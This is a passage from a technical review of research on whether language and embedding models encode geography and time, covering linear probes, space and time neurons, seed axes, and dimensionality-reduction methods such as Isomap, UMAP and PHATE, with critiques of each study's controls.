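The second test gave good results for places. A probe trained without landmarks locates them nearly as well as one trained with them, so the model seems to encode the locations of cities and landmarks along the same directions.

The first test is harder to interpret. The error for a held-out country more than doubles but stays far below chance. The probe usually placed the country in the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, the probe would have had no basis for choosing a direction. However, the model could also have a feature for "Southern Europe", which would let the probe place Italy in the right direction even if it had been trained only on Spain and Greece. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge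 this and call their evidence weak. For New York boroughs, the error is close to chance, which agrees with Garg's finding.

Date predictions hardly get worse when a century or decade is held out, probably because almost every held-out period has neighbours on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) came closer to identifying the location features. Instead of fixing a target such as latitude, as an ordinary probe does, Modell's method searches over smooth functions of position for those that a linear readout of the hidden states predicts best. On 17,381 US places and layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, some of these functions were easier to read out than either latitude or longitude. After a rotation that makes the functions as localised as possible, many of the top 32 picked out single US states. The rotation favours such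 patterns, so they don't prove that the model has a feature for Texas, but they do show that a linear readout can approximately separate many states. It is therefore hard to dismiss the explanation that the latitude probe is a weighted sum of state features. For release dates, by contrast, the easiest function to read out was almost exactly the year.

Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed that the model does something similar, placing each item by combining the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several scales. In that case, the objection and the claim that the model has a map would both be partly right, because enough overlapping regions make up a map.

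### Space neurons and time neurons

To see whether the model uses the location information that the probes find, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons that respond to location. Each layer of Llama-2 contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has one set of weights for reading the hidden state and another for writing to it. They searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's.

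A search using the probe found several individual neurons that track location or date. Projecting the hidden states onto the weights of one such neuron predicts latitude, longitude or date fairly well for all kinds of items in a dataset. The neurons' weights come from next-token training alone, so the directions are less likely to be an artifact of the probe, although the search did depend on the probe and therefore on the labels used to train it.

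They then intervened on a handful of neurons in Llama-2-7B, in two ways.

The first experiment used one time neuron, whose correlation with release dates was 0.77. Each prompt named a famous song, film or book and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token would give the decade. Gurnee and Tegmark set the neuron to the same value on every token and recorded the probabilities of the top five next tokens as they varied that value. For all three works, changing this neuron alone could change the predicted decade. They ran the same procedure on nine other neurons in the layer for comparison.

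In the second experiment, they set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten places in the text where next-token prediction worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate, and seven were Köppen codes for tropical climates. For the other, five were the word "Europe", after phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". For one of the time neurons, the list was mostly titles of singles and albums from the early 1990s.

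Gurnee and Tegmark describe the neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The first experiment gives some direct support for time, but it tested only three works. The evidence for space is much weaker. They never changed a space neuron to see whether the model would place a city somewhere else, and a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show the average effect. A neuron for "tropical" and a neuron for "Europe" would explain these results as well as neurons for latitude and longitude.

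Modell ran a larger test for time, using 1,400 songs, films and books. Modell added a vector representing a target year to the hidden state at the last token of each title, then measured how likely the model was to complete the release date with a year within two years of the target. The method worked best at layers 8 and 14 of 32 and had no effect from layer 20 on. Modell did not try it with locations.

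### Model size and uneven errors

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, filled the gap between the small models of 2021 and Llama-2. They ran ridge probes on the world dataset for eleven families of models, from tiny versions of BERT up to Llama-2. R² rose with model size within the families, and even very small models gave a recognisable map. Size was not the only factor, since BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, matched Pythia-1B, which is three times larger. The multilingual models did slightly worse than others of their size.

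Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give the probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each hidden state to a copy of itself, which slightly lowered the scores. But this check could hardly have detected the problem, because the copy gives the probe no new directions to fit. A ridge probe can split each weight equally between the two copies and make the same predictions with half the penalty. Reducing all models to the same number of principal components would be a better comparison.

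They also find that larger models are more "geographically biased", in the sense that their errors are less evenly spread. As the Pythia models grew, the error fell on every continent, but the Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure of inequality, rose. Both can happen because the Gini coefficient measures relative inequality. If the errors on two continents fall from 100 and 50 to 40 and 10, the gap between them shrinks from 50 to 30, yet the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.30 under the usual definition.

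Southern places had larger errors than northern ones, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Countries mentioned often in the training text had somewhat smaller errors, and a place's population made no difference. It is unclear how much of this is due to the model and how much to the probe. A penalised regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the training places, which tends to increase the errors for places far from that average. Godey and colleagues also used the squared error of the raw coordinates, and the jump in longitude at 180° may partly explain the poor results they report in Oceania.

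### Predicting a point on a globe

The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM*, by Jacob Drori, avoids that jump by predicting each place's three coordinates $(x, y, z)$ on a globe instead of its latitude and longitude. Drori used Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token 70% of the way through the model.

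If two neighbouring islands on the equator, at longitudes 179° and −179°, have almost the same hidden states, a linear probe has to predict almost the same longitude for both. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is 0°, which is on the other side of the world. Predicting three-dimensional coordinates instead helps because, on a globe of radius one, the islands are at (−0.9998, 0.0175, 0) and (−0.9998, −0.0175, 0). These points are only 0.035 apart, so one prediction can be nearly right for both.

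The predicted points may not lie on the globe's surface. The average of many places on the surface lies inside the globe, so uncertain predictions tend to fall below the surface. For a prediction $p = (x, y, z)$, the latitude is $\arcsin(z/\|p\|)$, and the longitude is the angle of $(x, y)$.

Drori reports an average error of 535 miles on the held-out 20% of places. Drori measured this in a straight line through the Earth, which at such distances is only about a kilometre shorter than the route along the surface.

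We can't tell from the post whether the model represents locations on a globe rather than on a flat map, because the post gives no error in miles for an ordinary latitude and longitude probe on the same places. Linear probes may well fit both, since each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all the ones discussed so far, but there is much less work on them. Outside researchers cannot access the hidden states of most commercial models and can only test their answers. *GPSBench*, for example, tests whether a model can name the city at 48.8566, 2.3522 (Paris).

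De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tested whether neighbouring places produce similar values inside Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, but did not predict coordinates. They found such spatial patterns using about 20,000 place names in the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states. But they added the province, state or country to each name and averaged the values over all the tokens, so places in the same province share part of their input. This guarantees some similarity between neighbours, as the researchers expected.

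*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models such as Llama-3.2-1B on descriptions of how places lie relative to each other. Linear probes could then recover the coordinates of single places, but a linear probe given the hidden states of two places predicted the distance between them with an R² of only 0.20. Distance is not a linear function of two positions, so this low score is not evidence of a bad map. For example, the distance between towns at positions $a$ and $b$ on a straight road is $|a - b|$, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ equals this both when $a > b$ and when $a < b$.

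The most recent models with published probes are gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested them on locations within Los Angeles and London, using descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before any extra training, nonlinear probes for latitude and longitude recovered little spatial order from the hidden states. The models were also poor at describing a spot from its coordinates, and two of the three did worse than picking a description at random from the training data. Training on the listings improved both results. This matches the New York scores from Llama-2 and suggests that open models of up to 20 billion parameters still had not formed detailed city maps without extra training. Chu and colleagues did not repeat the world-scale test, where Llama-2 did best.

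## Ordering places and dates with seed axes in commercial embedding models

Seed axes need only a model's output vectors and a few labelled examples, so researchers can use them on commercial models. Feuerstein and colleagues used seed axes to look for geography and time in models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI.

### How a seed axis scores a text

Researchers first used seed axes on static word embeddings. *Semantic projection* (2018), for example, placed words on lines from "small" to "big" and from "safe" to "dangerous", and the positions matched human judgments. Feuerstein and colleagues claim only to be the first to apply the method to time and geography in text embeddings.

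Take $K$ pairs of seeds, where $p_k$ is the embedding of a text from the high end of the scale (a late date, say) and $q_k$ the embedding of one from the low end. The axis is the sum of the differences, and the score of a text with embedding $c$ is its cosine with the axis:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - q_k), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\|c\|\,\|d\|}$$

If all embeddings have length one, this equals

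$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{\|d\|}\left(\sum_k \cos(c,p_k) - \sum_k \cos(c,q_k)\right)$$

A text therefore gets a high score if it is more similar to the late seeds than to the early ones. Feuerstein and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in date, so that everything else cancels out. But the sum doesn't depend on how the seeds are paired, so it is enough for the early and late groups to be alike on average apart from date.

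Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and places texts from 1900 at (1, 0) and texts from 1960 at (0, 1), with the years between them evenly spaced along a quarter circle. One seed from each end gives $d$ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), which has length 1.41. A text from 1920, at (0.87, 0.50), has a dot product with $d$ of −0.37, so its score is −0.37/1.41 = −0.26.

| Year | Embedding | Score |
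| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 (seed) | (1, 0) | −0.71 |
| 1920 | (0.87, 0.50) | −0.26 |
| 1940 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.26 |
| 1960 (seed) | (0, 1) | 0.71 |

The order is right, but the steps between scores are slightly unequal even though the years are evenly spaced. Because the scores are cosines, not years, Feuerstein and colleagues report Kendall's τ and the Pearson correlation $r$ instead of errors in years or kilometres.

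### Landmarks on a world map

The first geographic test used embeddings of landmark names alone. The landmarks were places with many Wikipedia page views or UNESCO World Heritage status, plus a few added by hand as extremes, including the Svalbard Global Seed Vault and the Golden Gate Bridge. The model was Google's text-embedding-004, which returns 768 numbers per text. Each axis used two pairs of seeds.

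| Axis | τ | $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latitude | 0.615 | 0.796 |
| Longitude | 0.795 | 0.941 |

A τ of 0.615 means about 81% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.795 means about 90%. Feuerstein and colleagues note that the latitudes are more tightly clustered, and small differences are harder to order. Longitude also separates the Americas, Europe and East Asia, and texts about these regions differ in many ways besides location.

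They then stretched the scores to fill the true range of latitudes and longitudes and drew a map. The stretching forces the northernmost and southernmost positions on the map to be right, so the latitudes of Svalbard and Cape Horn don't test the method. Their longitudes are a better test, and both were nearly correct. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu were also close to their true positions, but the Statue of Liberty was far from New York. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that its many replicas or the common words "statue" and "liberty" could explain the error, but they report no test of either idea. Embedding "Statue of Liberty, New York" would be an easy first test. Konkol and Brychcín had similar trouble with Kobe and Bismarck.

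It is hard to know how far these results extend beyond famous places and these particular seeds. Each axis has only four seeds, so one unusual name can tilt it considerably.

### Presidential speeches

The first test of time used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. Feuerstein and colleagues cut each speech to the maximum length the model accepts and used the speeches furthest apart in time as seeds. With one pair, the scores were unstable, so they recommend at least three. These are the values of τ for three pairs:

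| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 | ada-002 (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republican presidents | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democratic presidents | 0.71 | 0.80 |

They split the speeches by party so that seeds would differ less in anything other than date, but this makes the samples very small. At one speech a year, there are at most 32 speeches, 16 per party. For 16 items in random order, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so ada-002's lead on Democratic speeches, 0.80 against 0.71, is weak evidence that it is the better model for them.

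Feuerstein and colleagues suggest a baseline of zero, the average τ of a random order. This is right only if they left the seeds out of the ranking. They say they did so for the news test below, but don't say whether they did for the speeches. Seeds end up at the correct ends of the axis almost automatically, because the axis is built from their own vectors. With one pair, the late seed scores $(1 - p \cdot q)/\|d\|$ and the early seed scores the negative of this, whatever the texts are about. If the ranking of 16 speeches includes the six seeds, meaningless vectors would give an average τ of about 0.58, or 0.33 for all 32 speeches.

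Counting the seeds would also make τ rise with the number of pairs, which is what Feuerstein and colleagues observed. If the seeds were counted, removing the pairs they get right automatically would lower τ from 0.87 to roughly 0.69 for Republican speeches and from 0.71 to about 0.3 for Democratic speeches, so some signal would remain. The same doubt applies to the landmarks, where the size of the effect would depend on the number of places.

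The speeches also can't show whether the models track years or just presidents. The Democratic speeches are all by Bill Clinton or Barack Obama. Putting Clinton's speeches before Obama's, but shuffling each president's own speeches, would give an average τ of 0.53. Doing the same with all six presidents in the full set would give 0.81, higher than either model's result. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that changes in topic, jargon and grammar could produce the signal. They still found it after masking years, events and people's names, but they call these results preliminary and give no figures.

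### Daily news and dates beyond the seeds

A larger test used articles from the World section of a major newspaper, from May 2020 to October 2025. Feuerstein and colleagues embedded the title and subtitle of every article and averaged the vectors for each day. They tested several more models here, including the newer voyage-3-large, and chose seeds in three ways:

- **Extremes:** the first $K$ days are the early seeds and the last $K$ days the late ones.
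- **Random control:** $2K$ random days go into the two groups without regard to date.
- **Random sorted:** $2K$ random days go into the two groups by date, the earlier half against the later half.

All the models ordered the days well with extreme seeds. Sorted random seeds did better still when there were many of them, and far better than the random control, which rules out the possibility that any direction in such a large space would order the days. Their success also shows that the change over time runs through the whole period. They may do better than extreme seeds because the first few days share the same stories, as do the last few, so an axis between the first and last days partly measures the difference between those two sets of stories.

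When Feuerstein and colleagues cut the period into segments and built an axis for each, longer segments gave better orderings. In a short segment, differences between one day's news and the next can easily outweigh the slow change over time.

An axis worked best for dates between its seeds, and seeds close to the target dates worked better than distant ones. It failed to order dates before its early seeds or after its late ones. One possible reason is that news from long after the late seeds is about events that neither group of seeds mentions. If that news is equally similar to both groups, the two sums in the formula cancel and it scores zero, as a text from the middle of the period would.

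Curvature is another possible reason. Suppose the vectors in the toy example continue along the same circle after 1960:

| Year | Embedding | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 (seed) | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| 1980 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.97 |
| 2000 | (−0.87, 0.50) | 0.97 |
| 2020 | (−1, 0) | 0.71 |

The years 1980 and 2000 get the same score, as do 1960 and 2020. The vectors still change as regularly as before, but a straight axis through two points on a curve stops following the curve soon after those points.

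Feuerstein and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. They conclude that the axis reflects how the news changed during a particular period, not a universal direction of time. Gurnee and Tegmark's good results on held-out centuries were mostly interpolation too.

Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that seed axes could help search engines rank or tag texts by date. In *TEMPS*, Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) find a need for this because embedding-based search matches topics well but dates poorly. They left the embedding models unchanged and added a separate score for how well two texts match in time, which improved the ranking for every model they tried on three benchmarks. This is consistent with the news results, since the vectors can contain a direction that follows dates even when topic dominates the overall cosine similarity.

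A seed axis would solve only part of the problem, because it doesn't represent how long a period each text covers. A text about one day in 2020 and a text about the whole year could get the same score. Hassani and colleagues instead represent each text's time as a distribution, with a larger variance for a longer period.

### Three arcs of longitude

A straight axis can't represent longitude all the way around the globe, because the easternmost and westernmost places are neighbours. Feuerstein and colleagues therefore asked whether text-embedding-004 represents longitude as a circle. They took populated places with more than 2.5 million page views from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, divided the globe into three arcs and ordered the cities within each.

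| Arc, going east | τ | $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 | 0.931 |

The cities on the third arc, which crosses the 180th meridian, were in such good order that Feuerstein and colleagues suggest the model may represent longitude as a circle. They attribute the weak result for the second arc to its cities being close together.

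The third arc does count against the simplest alternative, a straight line from −180° to 180°. On such a line, Tokyo and Manhattan are on opposite sides, and going from one to the other means passing through Europe. The line would put Auckland on the wrong side of Tokyo and reverse the order of the American cities. But a closed circle isn't the only other possibility. Consider a horseshoe that covers 310 of a circle's 360 degrees, with its gap in the Pacific. This table shows where six cities would fall on an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan for each shape:

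| City | Longitude | Straight line | Closed circle | Horseshoe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | 140° | −0.78 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Auckland | 175° | −0.97 | −0.62 | −0.85 |
| Honolulu | −158° | 0.88 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Los Angeles | −118° | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Chicago | −88° | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Manhattan | −74° | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The straight line gets a τ of 0.07, while the circle and the horseshoe both get a perfect 1. The horseshoe would also order the cities in the other two arcs perfectly, so good ordering within all three arcs doesn't show that the ends meet.

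The fact that each arc starts where the previous one stops doesn't show that the cities lie near a common curve. Any three points form a triangle, so Manhattan, Budapest and Tokyo would connect in this way even in a model that didn't encode longitude. Each arc also has its own axis, and a city's score on one axis doesn't show where it lies in the hundreds of other dimensions.

Feuerstein and colleagues also made the test easier by embedding each city with its country, as in "Manhattan, United States". A model that placed only the countries correctly could get many of the pairs right.

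A better test would use two axes, one running from places near the 180th meridian to places near 0° and the other from places near 90° west to places near 90° east. If the embeddings arrange longitudes in a circle, the scores $a$ and $b$ on these axes should be proportional to the cosine and sine of the longitude $\lambda$, so the predicted longitude is the angle of the point $(a, b)$. The pair $(\cos\lambda, \sin\lambda)$ is continuous across the dateline, and *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023) lists it among the standard ways to encode longitude for a model.

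The researcher would then measure the error around the circle for cities that were not seeds, especially those on either side of the 180th meridian. Two places at longitudes 175° and −175° are ten degrees apart. A closed circle would preserve that distance, while the horseshoe would put them 59 degrees apart.

This test still uses known longitudes to build the axes, so it would need a second check on the distances between the original embeddings. If the loop closes, crossing the 180th meridian should increase the distance between two vectors no more than crossing any other meridian does. Few well-known places lie near the 180th meridian, and those that do also differ in language and size, so the comparison would have to account for those differences. Feuerstein and colleagues say they are working on a circular projection. Direct tests for loops already exist for other cycles, such as the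 months of the year.

### Missing controls and older models

*On the rankability of visual embeddings* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2025) shows which controls would make these results easier to interpret. The study tested whether directions in image embeddings order photographs by properties such as the age of a face or the decade of the picture. It also built axes from extreme examples. On one set of faces, two seeds, one young face and one old one, were enough for an average rank correlation with age of about 0.75.

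They also tested untrained networks with random weights. Regressions on these networks' vectors ordered photographs by decade with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.68 for trained networks. The input contains clues that survive even random processing, so zero is too low a baseline. Names contain clues too, as Garg's spelling-only regressions show. Feuerstein and colleagues compare their models only with the truth and, for the news, with random seeds. Comparing them with an untrained model or a simple count of letters would show how much of the order comes from training.

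Sonthalia and colleagues then applied axes learned on one dataset to another. An age axis learned on one set of faces ordered a second set with a correlation of 0.68, and an axis learned on the second set ordered the first with a correlation of 0.55. Axes for the beauty of a photograph transferred less well. One had a correlation of 0.45 with beauty in another dataset but 0.49 with the number of people in a set of crowd photographs. An axis can therefore order items by a property it was never meant to measure. The equivalent test for time would use an axis built from the speeches to order the news from the same years. If the axis failed to order the news, it would probably reflect changes in presidential speeches more than time.

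The models are also getting old. OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* page calls that model an "older embedding model". Google's *Gemini deprecations* page gives 14 January 2026 as the shutdown date for text-embedding-004 on the Gemini API and recommends gemini-embedding-2 instead. Google Cloud, a separate service, lists the same model's retirement date as 1 April 2027. After that, researchers won't be able to repeat the landmark and longitude tests on the original model through either service. They also can't reuse the old axes on a new model, which arranges its vectors differently, but the method is cheap enough to rerun from the beginning.

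*ChunQiuTR* (2026), a benchmark for finding entries in classical Chinese annals by date, covers more recent models, including Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. But it measures whether a search returns the right entry, and a model could do badly at this even if one direction in its vectors put all the entries in chronological order.

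## What Isomap, UMAP and PHATE preserve when they flatten embeddings

A seed axis is a straight line, so it stops working when the embeddings of a continuous property curve away from it. To see the whole arrangement, researchers flatten the vectors into two dimensions without using seeds or labels. The common methods preserve different things, and any of them can lose a map that the vectors contain or introduce false patterns.

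### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the embeddings with their average subtracted, the first component is

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \|Xv\|^2$$

Each principal component after the first is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier ones. A flat PCA map keeps the first two components. Classical multidimensional scaling of straight-line distances gives the same map.

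Take the dates from the toy example of a seed axis, with the years 1900 to 2020 evenly spaced along a half circle, and reduce them to one dimension:

| Year | Embedding | PCA | Isomap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | (1, 0) | −1.00 | −1.55 |
| 1920 | (0.87, 0.50) | −0.87 | −1.04 |
| 1940 | (0.50, 0.87) | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| 1960 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1980 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2000 | (−0.87, 0.50) | 0.87 | 1.04 |
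| 2020 | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.55 |

PCA gets the order right but shrinks the gap between 1900 and 1920 to about a quarter of the gap between 1940 and 1960. If the dates continued to 2080, three quarters of the way around the circle, PCA would get the order wrong too, putting 1900 and 1960 in the same place. A second component would fix this example, but a curve that bends through dozens of dimensions can overlap itself in any flat projection.

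### Isomap

Isomap, which dates from 2000, is a small change to multidimensional scaling, as the blog post *Isomap* points out. It replaces straight-line distances with estimates of geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the curve or surface:

1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, and give each link the straight-line distance as its length.
2. Find the shortest path through the links between every pair of points.
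3. Apply classical multidimensional scaling to the path lengths.

In the example, suppose each year is linked only to the years just before and after it. Each link is 0.52 long, so the path from 1900 to 2020 is 3.11 long. The true distance along the half circle is 3.14, and the straight-line distance is 2. Scaling the path lengths gives the evenly spaced positions in the last column.

Isomap's result depends on the number of neighbours. With too few, the graph splits into disconnected pieces. Too many create links that cut across the curve, and if every point is linked to every other, Isomap gives the same map as PCA. Even one bad link can distort many distances. If London in Ontario and London in England had similar vectors, a link between them could become part of the shortest path from almost anywhere in Canada to almost anywhere in Europe.

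### UMAP and PHATE

UMAP keeps neighbourhoods instead of distances. For a point $i$ and one of its nearest neighbours $j$, it computes a weight

$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ adjusts to how crowded the area is. After combining the two weights for each pair, UMAP moves points around on the plane until closeness there matches the weights, pulling neighbours together and pushing other pairs apart.

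Because of $\rho_i$, a town's closest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, whether it is 5 km away or 500 km, so UMAP would tend to enlarge crowded Europe and shrink the empty Sahara even if it started from a perfect map. Pairs that aren't neighbours all have a weight of zero. If neither Warsaw nor Tokyo is among Lisbon's neighbours, UMAP pushes both away from Lisbon without accounting for Tokyo's much greater distance. Long distances on a UMAP map are determined only indirectly, by chains of neighbours and the starting arrangement. The older method t-SNE is similar in this respect.

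PHATE models a random walk that jumps from point to point, mostly between close neighbours. It converts the distances between points into jump probabilities, stores them in a matrix $P$ whose rows each add up to 1, and raises $P$ to the power $t$. Row $i$ of $P^t$ gives the probability that a walk starting at point $i$ is at each point after $t$ jumps. PHATE then takes logarithms of these probabilities, measures how much the rows differ, and applies multidimensional scaling to the differences.

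PHATE treats two points as close if random walkers starting from each tend to end up in the same places. This distance depends on all the paths between the points, while Isomap uses only the shortest. A single false link carries few walkers, so it should do less harm in PHATE than in Isomap. The drawback is that two regions joined only by a narrow connection look far apart, even if the path between them is short.

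### Unrolling a sheet with known coordinates

Candanedo and Patiño (2026), in *Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction*, tested three methods on a surface whose correct flat layout they knew. They scattered points evenly over a 60-by-10 rectangle and rolled it into a three-dimensional spiral without stretching it. Points on neighbouring layers of the roll are close in straight-line distance but far apart along the sheet, so PCA mixes them up.

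They compared Isomap, UMAP and diffusion maps, an older method that uses a random walk like PHATE's but takes the eigenvectors of $P$ as coordinates. Each method produced between 1 and 1,024 coordinates per point, $U$. Candanedo and Patiño then fitted a linear readout to the true positions $Q$ and measured the error that remained:

$$\min_{L,\,b} \|Q - (UL + b)\|_F^2$$

Isomap had a low error with very few coordinates but hardly improved with more, presumably because its path lengths are only approximate. UMAP captured much of the sheet with few coordinates and improved with more. Diffusion maps did badly with few coordinates but had the lowest error of all with the most.

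The shape of the rectangle explains the slow start. The eigenvectors approximate waves on the sheet, which come in order of how gradually they vary. At position $s$ along the length and $h$ up the height, the waves are

$$\cos\frac{m\pi s}{60}\,\cos\frac{n\pi h}{10}, \qquad m, n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

and the order depends on $(m/60)^2 + (n/10)^2$. Apart from the constant, the first five waves vary only along the length, so no pair of them can show the sheet's height. The first two are $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, with $\theta = \pi s/60$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A flat sheet looks like a thin curve, and a researcher who trusted the plot would report a bend that isn't there.

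The error measure gives more weight to the sheet's length than to its height. The length has a variance of $60^2/12 = 300$, compared with 8.3 for the height, so a method that lost the height entirely could still explain 97% of the total. The final result favouring diffusion maps is also weaker than it looks, because Candanedo and Patiño fitted the readout and measured the error on the same points. They added diffusion coordinates to the existing ones, which cannot raise the error of a least-squares fit on those points, even if the new coordinates are random numbers.

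The readout uses the true positions, as a linear probe does. Isomap's result is the most useful for recovery without labels because it needed so few coordinates. But the even, smooth surface in three dimensions was close to an ideal case for Isomap.

### Flattening a globe

Unlike a rolled sheet, the surface of a globe can't be flattened without distorting distances. Two opposite points on the equator, A and C, are about 20,000 km apart along the surface. The North Pole is about 10,000 km from both, and so is B, the point on the equator halfway between them. On a flat map that preserved these distances, only the midpoint of the line between A and C would be 10,000 km from both, so the pole and B would have to share that spot, even though they are about 10,000 km apart on the globe.

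Isomap couldn't reproduce the surface distances of a whole globe exactly in any number of dimensions, even from perfect embeddings, because it would have to put every point on the equator at the midpoint between the poles. Straight-line distances through the Earth do fit in three dimensions, the number that the probe in *There is a globe in your LLM* used. A flat PCA map of evenly spread places would keep only two of those dimensions, or 67% of the variance, and would overlay one hemisphere on the other.

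The Earth's curvature hardly matters for smaller areas. The circumference of a circle 3,000 km across is only about 1% shorter on the globe than on a plane. If a flat map of Europe comes out poorly, the problem is therefore in the embeddings or the method, but curvature may be partly responsible for a poor flat map of the world.

### Trustworthiness

When a method folds or squashes a surface, points that were far apart can land next to each other. Trustworthiness is a score for these false neighbours. For each point $i$, let $U_k(i)$ be the points that are among its $k$ nearest on the flat map but not among its $k$ nearest in the original space. If $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by distance from $i$ in the original space, then for $n$ points

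$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \bigl(r(i,j) - k\bigr)$$

With ten towns and $k = 2$, the fraction in front of the sum is 1/130. If one town has a false neighbour that was really its seventh nearest, the penalty is 7 − 2 = 5 and the score is 1 − 5/130, or 0.96. If all ten towns have such a neighbour, the score drops to 0.62. A companion score, continuity, drops when the map separates true neighbours. A world map that splits the Pacific could have high trustworthiness and lower continuity.

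Trustworthiness is easy to overrate because a random arrangement of 100 points averages about 0.52, not 0, when $k = 10$. *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026), which compared land-use maps of 100 cities, shows that trustworthiness can be high even when many nearest neighbours change. Across 54 combinations of UMAP settings and random starts, trustworthiness was between 0.854 and 0.914, but a corrected score for how many of the ten nearest neighbours stayed the same was only 0.516 to 0.597.

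Trustworthiness also compares the flat map only with the embeddings, so a high score doesn't show that the map matches the Earth. If a model arranged cities by population, a flat map that preserved that arrangement would score high but contain no geography. A recovery test therefore needs trustworthiness to check the flattening and a separate score, such as the correlation after Procrustes alignment, to check the map against real locations.

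### Settings and random starts

In *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*, Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024) measured how much maps of text collections depend on choices unrelated to the texts. They used three collections of 3,142 to 18,846 documents each and represented the documents in six ways, from raw word counts to two text embedding models. They then flattened these representations with multidimensional scaling, self-organising maps (which place documents on a grid), t-SNE and UMAP. This produced 38,941 maps and took about 49,000 hours of processor time.

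They then compared pairs of maps that differed either in one setting or only in the random start. UMAP's neighbourhoods changed considerably with its settings, while its large-scale layout was more stable. t-SNE was the most stable of the three methods whose settings made a difference, which contradicts its reputation. When only the random start changed, t-SNE kept neighbourhoods best and UMAP kept the large-scale layout best. The step-by-step version of multidimensional scaling could give quite different neighbourhoods from one start to the next. The classical version has no random start.

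The comparison of settings is not entirely fair to UMAP. Atzberger and colleagues compared adjacent values from a list. For UMAP's number of neighbours, the list was 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, so every step at least doubled the value. The corresponding setting in t-SNE went from 5 to 55 in steps of 10, so only the first step at least doubled the value. It's not surprising that UMAP changed more, given its larger steps.

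Stability is also different from accuracy, since a method that drew the same wrong map every time would get a perfect stability score. When Atzberger and colleagues added noise to the word counts, maps based on one of the older representations, a topic model called LDA, hardly changed. They didn't test Isomap or PHATE, so there is no comparable evidence for either.

### Choosing PHATE by eye

In *Geometric Patterns of Meaning*, Gong (2026) applied PHATE to the embeddings of 1,260 English, Chinese and German words and numbers, plus some emoji. Most of the embeddings came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small multilingual text embedding model. Gong reports that words on the same topic form clusters, that derived words such as "worker" and "workplace" branch off from "work", and that powers of ten follow a spiral.

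Gong first compared twelve methods: PHATE, TriMap, PaCMAP, UMAP, Isomap, locally linear embedding, spectral embedding, PCA, kernel PCA, multidimensional scaling, ForceAtlas2 and t-SNE. Gong judged PHATE best using written descriptions of the charts, without numerical scores. The description of PHATE's chart is "Clear semantic clustering with coherent branching patterns", while Isomap's chart is described as having most words in a "central blob". Gong's descriptions of UMAP are inconsistent, because the table describes a "single massive central cluster" but Gong criticises UMAP in the text for separating related groups of words.

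Gong gives the settings for PHATE (10 neighbours, a decay of 10 and 20 steps) but not for the other methods, so some of them may have performed worse because of poor settings. The reasoning is also circular, because Gong chose PHATE for showing clusters and branches, then presented them as a finding about language and even suggested that they reflect universal principles of human thought. PHATE's developers designed it to bring out gradual transitions in biological data, so it may draw branches more readily than other methods.

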